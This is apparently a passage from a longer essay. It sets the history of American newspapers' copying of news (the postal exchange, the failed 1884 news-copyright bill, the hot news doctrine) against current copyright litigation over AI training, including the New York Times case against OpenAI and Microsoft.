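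He gave no method, and the comparison is wrong, because NASA's budget was then about $25 billion. The $40 billion also cannot be an ordinary adjustment for inflation, because the entire Post Office spent less than $5 million in 1840, which would be under $200 million at today's prices. The figure makes more sense as a share of the economy. Forty billion dollars was about 0.14 percent of US output in 2024, and the same share of 1840 output would have been a little over $2 million, nearly half of what the Post Office spent. That is conceivable for a service that carried newspapers far below the price of letters, but it is a rough estimate of relative effort and little guide to what a subsidy would cost now.

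It would also be an enormous sum for journalism, nearly $120 per person at the present population. Victor Pickard, a media scholar on the same panel, put federal spending on American public broadcasting at $1.58 per person and British spending on the BBC at about $100. Waldman was asking for far less, about $1 billion a year from all levels of government, to be reached over ten years.

His lesson and Jarvis's can both be true because they rest on different parts of the Act. Free exchange made copying cheap, while the low postage rate for subscribers helped newspapers sell copies and so pay for whatever reporting they did. Jarvis himself acknowledged the cheap postage.

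The two provisions made sense together. Free copying harms news producers less when some of their income is safe from it, and a public subsidy buys more when others may pass the news on. Jarvis suggested a similar arrangement at the panel. He argued that if the public pays for news, everybody should be able to read it, so governments could buy articles out from behind paywalls. Pickard described a working example in Britain, where the BBC pays for 165 reporters in local newsrooms. He said the programme costs about $10 million a year and anyone may use the reporters' work.

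A paper made up entirely of clippings paid the same cheap postage rate as one that employed reporters, a weakness that the newer proposals are meant to avoid. Waldman prefers tax credits for hiring journalists, which follow fixed rules and give officials no say over coverage. Illinois has such a credit, and he says it has helped 120 newsrooms, two thirds of them with six employees or fewer.

Waldman and Jarvis disagree over who should pay. Waldman wants AI companies to compensate news organisations for the content behind their answers, and he also proposes a "mitigation fee" on the largest technology companies to fund local news. Unlike a general duty to license, the fee would be compatible with free training, since a company could owe it without asking any publisher's permission. Jarvis told the panel that government support gives him "hives", but he included taxes to pay for hiring journalists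 among the alternatives he thought legislators should consider.

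## What later history and the courts show

American newspapers copied each other's news for decades at little legal risk, and the reason affects whether AI companies can cite the practice as a precedent. If lawmakers and judges kept news free on purpose, AI companies can claim to be part of a legal tradition. But newspapers may have tolerated copying only because it did them no harm, and in that case their tolerance is a poor argument for copying that harms them.

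### Why news had no copyright

The US copyright statute of 1790 was modeled on Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, and neither mentioned newspapers. In Journalism History's *Slauter podcast*, the historian Will Slauter says that nothing in the British law clearly excluded news reports, but most newspaper publishers had no interest in using the law. Evening papers copied morning papers and weeklies copied dailies, so a right to block copying would probably have cost many publishers more than it earned them.

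Some editors also thought nobody should own news. Slauter's *Who Owns the News?* describes the *Grub-Street Journal*, a London weekly whose editor compiled a news digest from eight to ten other papers and always named his sources. When critics accused him of piracy in 1733, he replied that comparing reports helped stop false news. He accepted that original poems and essays might be literary property, but saw no property in news that a publisher had merely paid people to collect.

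It is unclear whether Congress shared that view in 1790. In October 1791 President Washington told Congress that the post office was important for spreading knowledge of the government's laws and proceedings. That December James Madison, then a congressman, argued in a newspaper essay that circulating newspapers among all the people had the same effect as making the country smaller. Both remarks support Jarvis's view that the founders wanted the post to connect the nation, but neither deals with reprinting or the free exchange of papers between printers.

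The publishers of a New York paper that listed market prices claimed copyright in it as a book, and in 1828 they sued a rival for republishing information from it. The judge in *Clayton v. Stone* (1829) ruled against them. He reasoned that copyright was meant to promote works that made a lasting contribution to learning, which a list of constantly changing prices did not. According to Slauter, this principle held for decades.

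*Clayton* is better evidence for Jarvis than the silence of the 1790 statute, because a publisher asked for protection and the judge refused it on principle. But the case also shows that some publishers objected when a competitor copied news they were selling.

Some publishers registered newspapers or individual articles anyway, and an 1891 statute treated each issue of a periodical as a separate publication that its owner could copyright. In 1909 Congress listed newspapers by name. People still disagreed about whether that protected an ordinary news report, which often had no named author and consisted mostly of facts. Jarvis's summary therefore agrees with Slauter's history on the main point, though 1909 is a slightly oversimplified starting date. The *Times*'s claim of strong protection since the founding conflicts with that history.

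### What editors objected to

Slauter found that editors cared about more than credit, which Jarvis has said was all they asked for. In the half-century before the telegraph agencies, Slauter says, editors worked out shared norms about what others could copy, how soon, and with what acknowledgement. They welcomed copying by a paper in another city that named its source, since it spread their reputation, but complained when a paper in their own city copied them and competed for the same readers. A daily might not mind a weekly copying it, because the daily had already profited from being first, while a morning paper might well object to an evening one.

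These editors judged copying largely by how it affected their sales. They would probably have resented an AI service that answered their readers' questions about this morning's news, but would have had less reason to mind a company training a model on articles from years ago.

### The telegraph and the 1884 bill

The telegraph made news more expensive to gather and more valuable to whoever had it first. American newspapers began to pool the cost in the late 1840s through the organisations that became the Associated Press (AP). Over the following decades, news came less from thousands of editors swapping papers and more from a few agencies that sold it.

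Slauter warns against crediting the telegraph alone, because Britain acquired it at about the same time and its publishers behaved differently. London newspapers were already asking for a special copyright in news in the 1830s, because they feared that lower newspaper taxes would bring in cheap rivals that relied on copying. They never got that copyright. Provincial papers later formed a cooperative, the Press Association, to gather their own news, and so had less need to copy.

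In the United States, two forerunners of the modern AP, worried about a new rival agency called United Press, lobbied in the 1880s for a special copyright protecting news for a matter of hours. Small newspapers outside the AP led the opposition. They had long relied on copying and feared the AP would gain a monopoly over information. Petitioners against the 1884 bill asked how anyone could copyright a fact if nobody could create one. The bill failed.

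This episode is a better precedent for Jarvis than the Post Office Act. In 1884 news agencies asked Congress directly for a right to stop copying and did not get it, even though gathering news had become costly and free exchange had ended eleven years earlier. However, the bill's opponents were newspapers defending small publishers against a dominant company. Their argument would count against giving large publishers control of the news, but it hardly supports helping the largest AI companies.

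### Hot news

The AP eventually got some protection from the Supreme Court. During the First World War, a rival agency, William Randolph Hearst's International News Service (INS), took AP reports from bulletin boards and early editions in the East and wired them to its own customers, sometimes after rewording them. Because of the time difference, a customer in the West could print the news as early as the local AP paper did. Copyright did little to help the AP, which had not registered its dispatches and wanted to protect facts as well as wording.

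In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the majority held that news was "quasi property" between competitors. Readers could repeat it freely, but a rival agency could not sell it while it still had commercial value. The majority accused INS of trying to reap where it had not sown, and publishers now make a similar accusation against AI companies.

Two other opinions bear on the argument over AI. Justice Holmes would have let INS publish the news immediately if it credited the AP, and otherwise only after a delay. That would have turned something like the scissors editors' custom into law, but only one other justice joined him. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that facts, once published, become "free as the air to common use", and that profiting from another's labour is not in itself unlawful. He conceded that INS's conduct looked unfair, but thought legislators better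 placed than judges to weigh a new right against the public interest. He suggested they might let an agency claim damages but not stop publication, which would be fairly close to a compulsory licence.

Almost immediately after the AP's victory, its general manager, Melville Stone, admitted that the AP itself would now have to stop simply rewriting stories from other papers. He did not expect rivals to be as careful.

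The ruling became known as the hot news doctrine, and Nieman Reports' *A Potential Weapon Against Content Thievery* recounts how later courts narrowed it. In 1997 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the National Basketball Association's claim against a Motorola device that relayed live scores. It preserved the doctrine for narrower cases, in which a direct competitor takes time-sensitive information without bearing the cost of gathering it. In 2011 the same court ruled against financial firms whose stock recommendations a website, TheFlyOnTheWall.com, had been passing on to its subscribers. It lifted a lower court's order that the site wait between half an hour and several hours before doing so, because nobody can own facts under federal copyright law.

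In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the *Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, followed those decisions and dismissed the newspaper's hot news claim. According to Nieman Reports, he did not regard training on the paper's stories as free-riding, but accepted that a hot news claim could still succeed against a distributor that was free-riding.

That seems right for training, because hot news keeps its value for hours or days, and more than 95 percent of the *Times* articles at issue appeared before November 2015, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Nieman Reports describes a better candidate for a hot news claim. Minutes after Duke University's student newspaper reported a pole vaulter's victory, an AI podcast called Durham News Today released a short report that seemed to draw heavily on the story. A nineteenth-century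 editor would have objected to this copying, because the podcast served the same town on the same day.

### Is training like reading or like reprinting?

Developers copy whole articles to train on them, so publishers also have an ordinary copyright claim. Whether the copying is fair use depends mainly on what it is for and how it affects the market for the originals.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup came close to Jarvis's view. He said the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. He called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", and noted that the authors did not claim that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their work. But he refused to excuse the company for building a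 permanent library out of pirated books. Comparing training to reading left open whether the books had been obtained lawfully. That question rarely arose for scissors editors, because newspaper owners mailed them the papers they clipped.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He reasoned that teaching children to write does not give one person the means to produce countless competing works with very little effort. He thought AI-generated text could crowd out human writing without copying any of it, a harm now called market dilution, and that this would often make training without permission illegal. Meta won because the authors who sued had produced hardly any evidence of such harm.

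The US Copyright Office had also rejected the analogy with human learning in a report that May. It argued that people remember what they read imperfectly, while developers make exact copies and produce a model that can write at superhuman speed. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It was more doubtful that fair use would cover systems that fetch works such as news articles and summarise them. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before the government stepped in, so it did not recommend the compulsory licence that Jarvis had opposed.

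The Justice Department has since sided with OpenAI, according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026). The department's filing of 1 September 2026 argues that market dilution is not a harm that copyright law recognises. The law professor Matthew Sag agrees, and stresses that Chhabria did not need his remarks on dilution to reach his decision and that neither side had briefed him on the idea.

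On 29 September 2026 the AI company ROSS Intelligence lost to Thomson Reuters in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had built a search engine for legal research to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judges' opinions. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on headnotes, and the trial judge found that they had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes.

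In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a "highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

The ruling against ROSS weakens the argument that anyone who accepts reprinting must accept training even more readily. ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. A company can therefore infringe copyright by training a competing product, even if the product never repeats the text it learned from.

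The ruling's application to chatbots is less certain. ROSS's system generated no new text and served the same customers as Westlaw, whereas a chatbot has many uses unrelated to news. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) treats the ruling as a warning to chatbot developers; Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposing view that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The same dispute could arise over news, because there are few ways to write that a mayor has resigned.

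### The *New York Times* case

Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training a language model is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations all asked him to rule without a trial. The publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counted 29 briefs supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the defendants and 8 supporting neither. The case was still pending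 in late November.

OpenAI has produced the most detailed evidence so far on whether models reprint the news they trained on. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles. The low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people ask a chatbot for old newspaper articles. In a better test, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 answers and no reproductions. The publishers' experts did extract some text, using settings that ordinary users don't have and over 250 million prompts. By OpenAI's account, they extracted text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each.

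Jarvis therefore seems right that models rarely reprint what they have learned. But these tests measured exact copying, so they would have missed the kind of quick rewriting that Hill's editor did.

The publishers rely more on the argument that AI output substitutes for their work. The *Times* says that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are poor guides because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of offering links. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a supporting brief that a market for training licences already exists, so developers who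 don't pay are harming it.

OpenAI replies that copyright law counts lost sales only when they come from copying an article's wording, not when readers get the facts elsewhere. It adds that an economist it hired found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. His finding can be true even though Google's AI summaries reduce clicks, because he studied a different product. If Stein accepts the legal point, publishers could lose even if they prove that AI answers reduce their readership.

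When ChatGPT browses the web for an answer, OpenAI has a further defence, which is the closest thing in its motion to the newspaper exchange. The company says that publishers knew about its browsing bot and how to block it, and that they gave an implied licence by leaving it unblocked. The *Times* waited nearly a year to block it. The publishers deny that any such licence existed, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary of their reply.

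The history favours the publishers here, because mailing a paper to a chosen editor is much better evidence of consent than failing to block a bot. In dismissing a different claim by the publisher Ziff Davis, the court also held that robots.txt directives are "merely requests". If refusing through robots.txt has so little legal force, it seems odd to treat not refusing as strong evidence of consent.

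The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position in its brief (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). It considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. Jarvis made much the same distinction in 2024.

The newspaper exchange seems to have had no influence on the AI cases. One of the 56 outside briefs may mention it, but no court appears to have relied on it. OpenAI has more to gain from the precedent than almost anyone, yet its motion cites neither the exchange nor the 1792 Act. The oldest case it cites is *International News Service v. Associated Press*. The AP won that case, but OpenAI cites it because the majority and Brandeis agreed that copyright in a news report does not extend to the facts.
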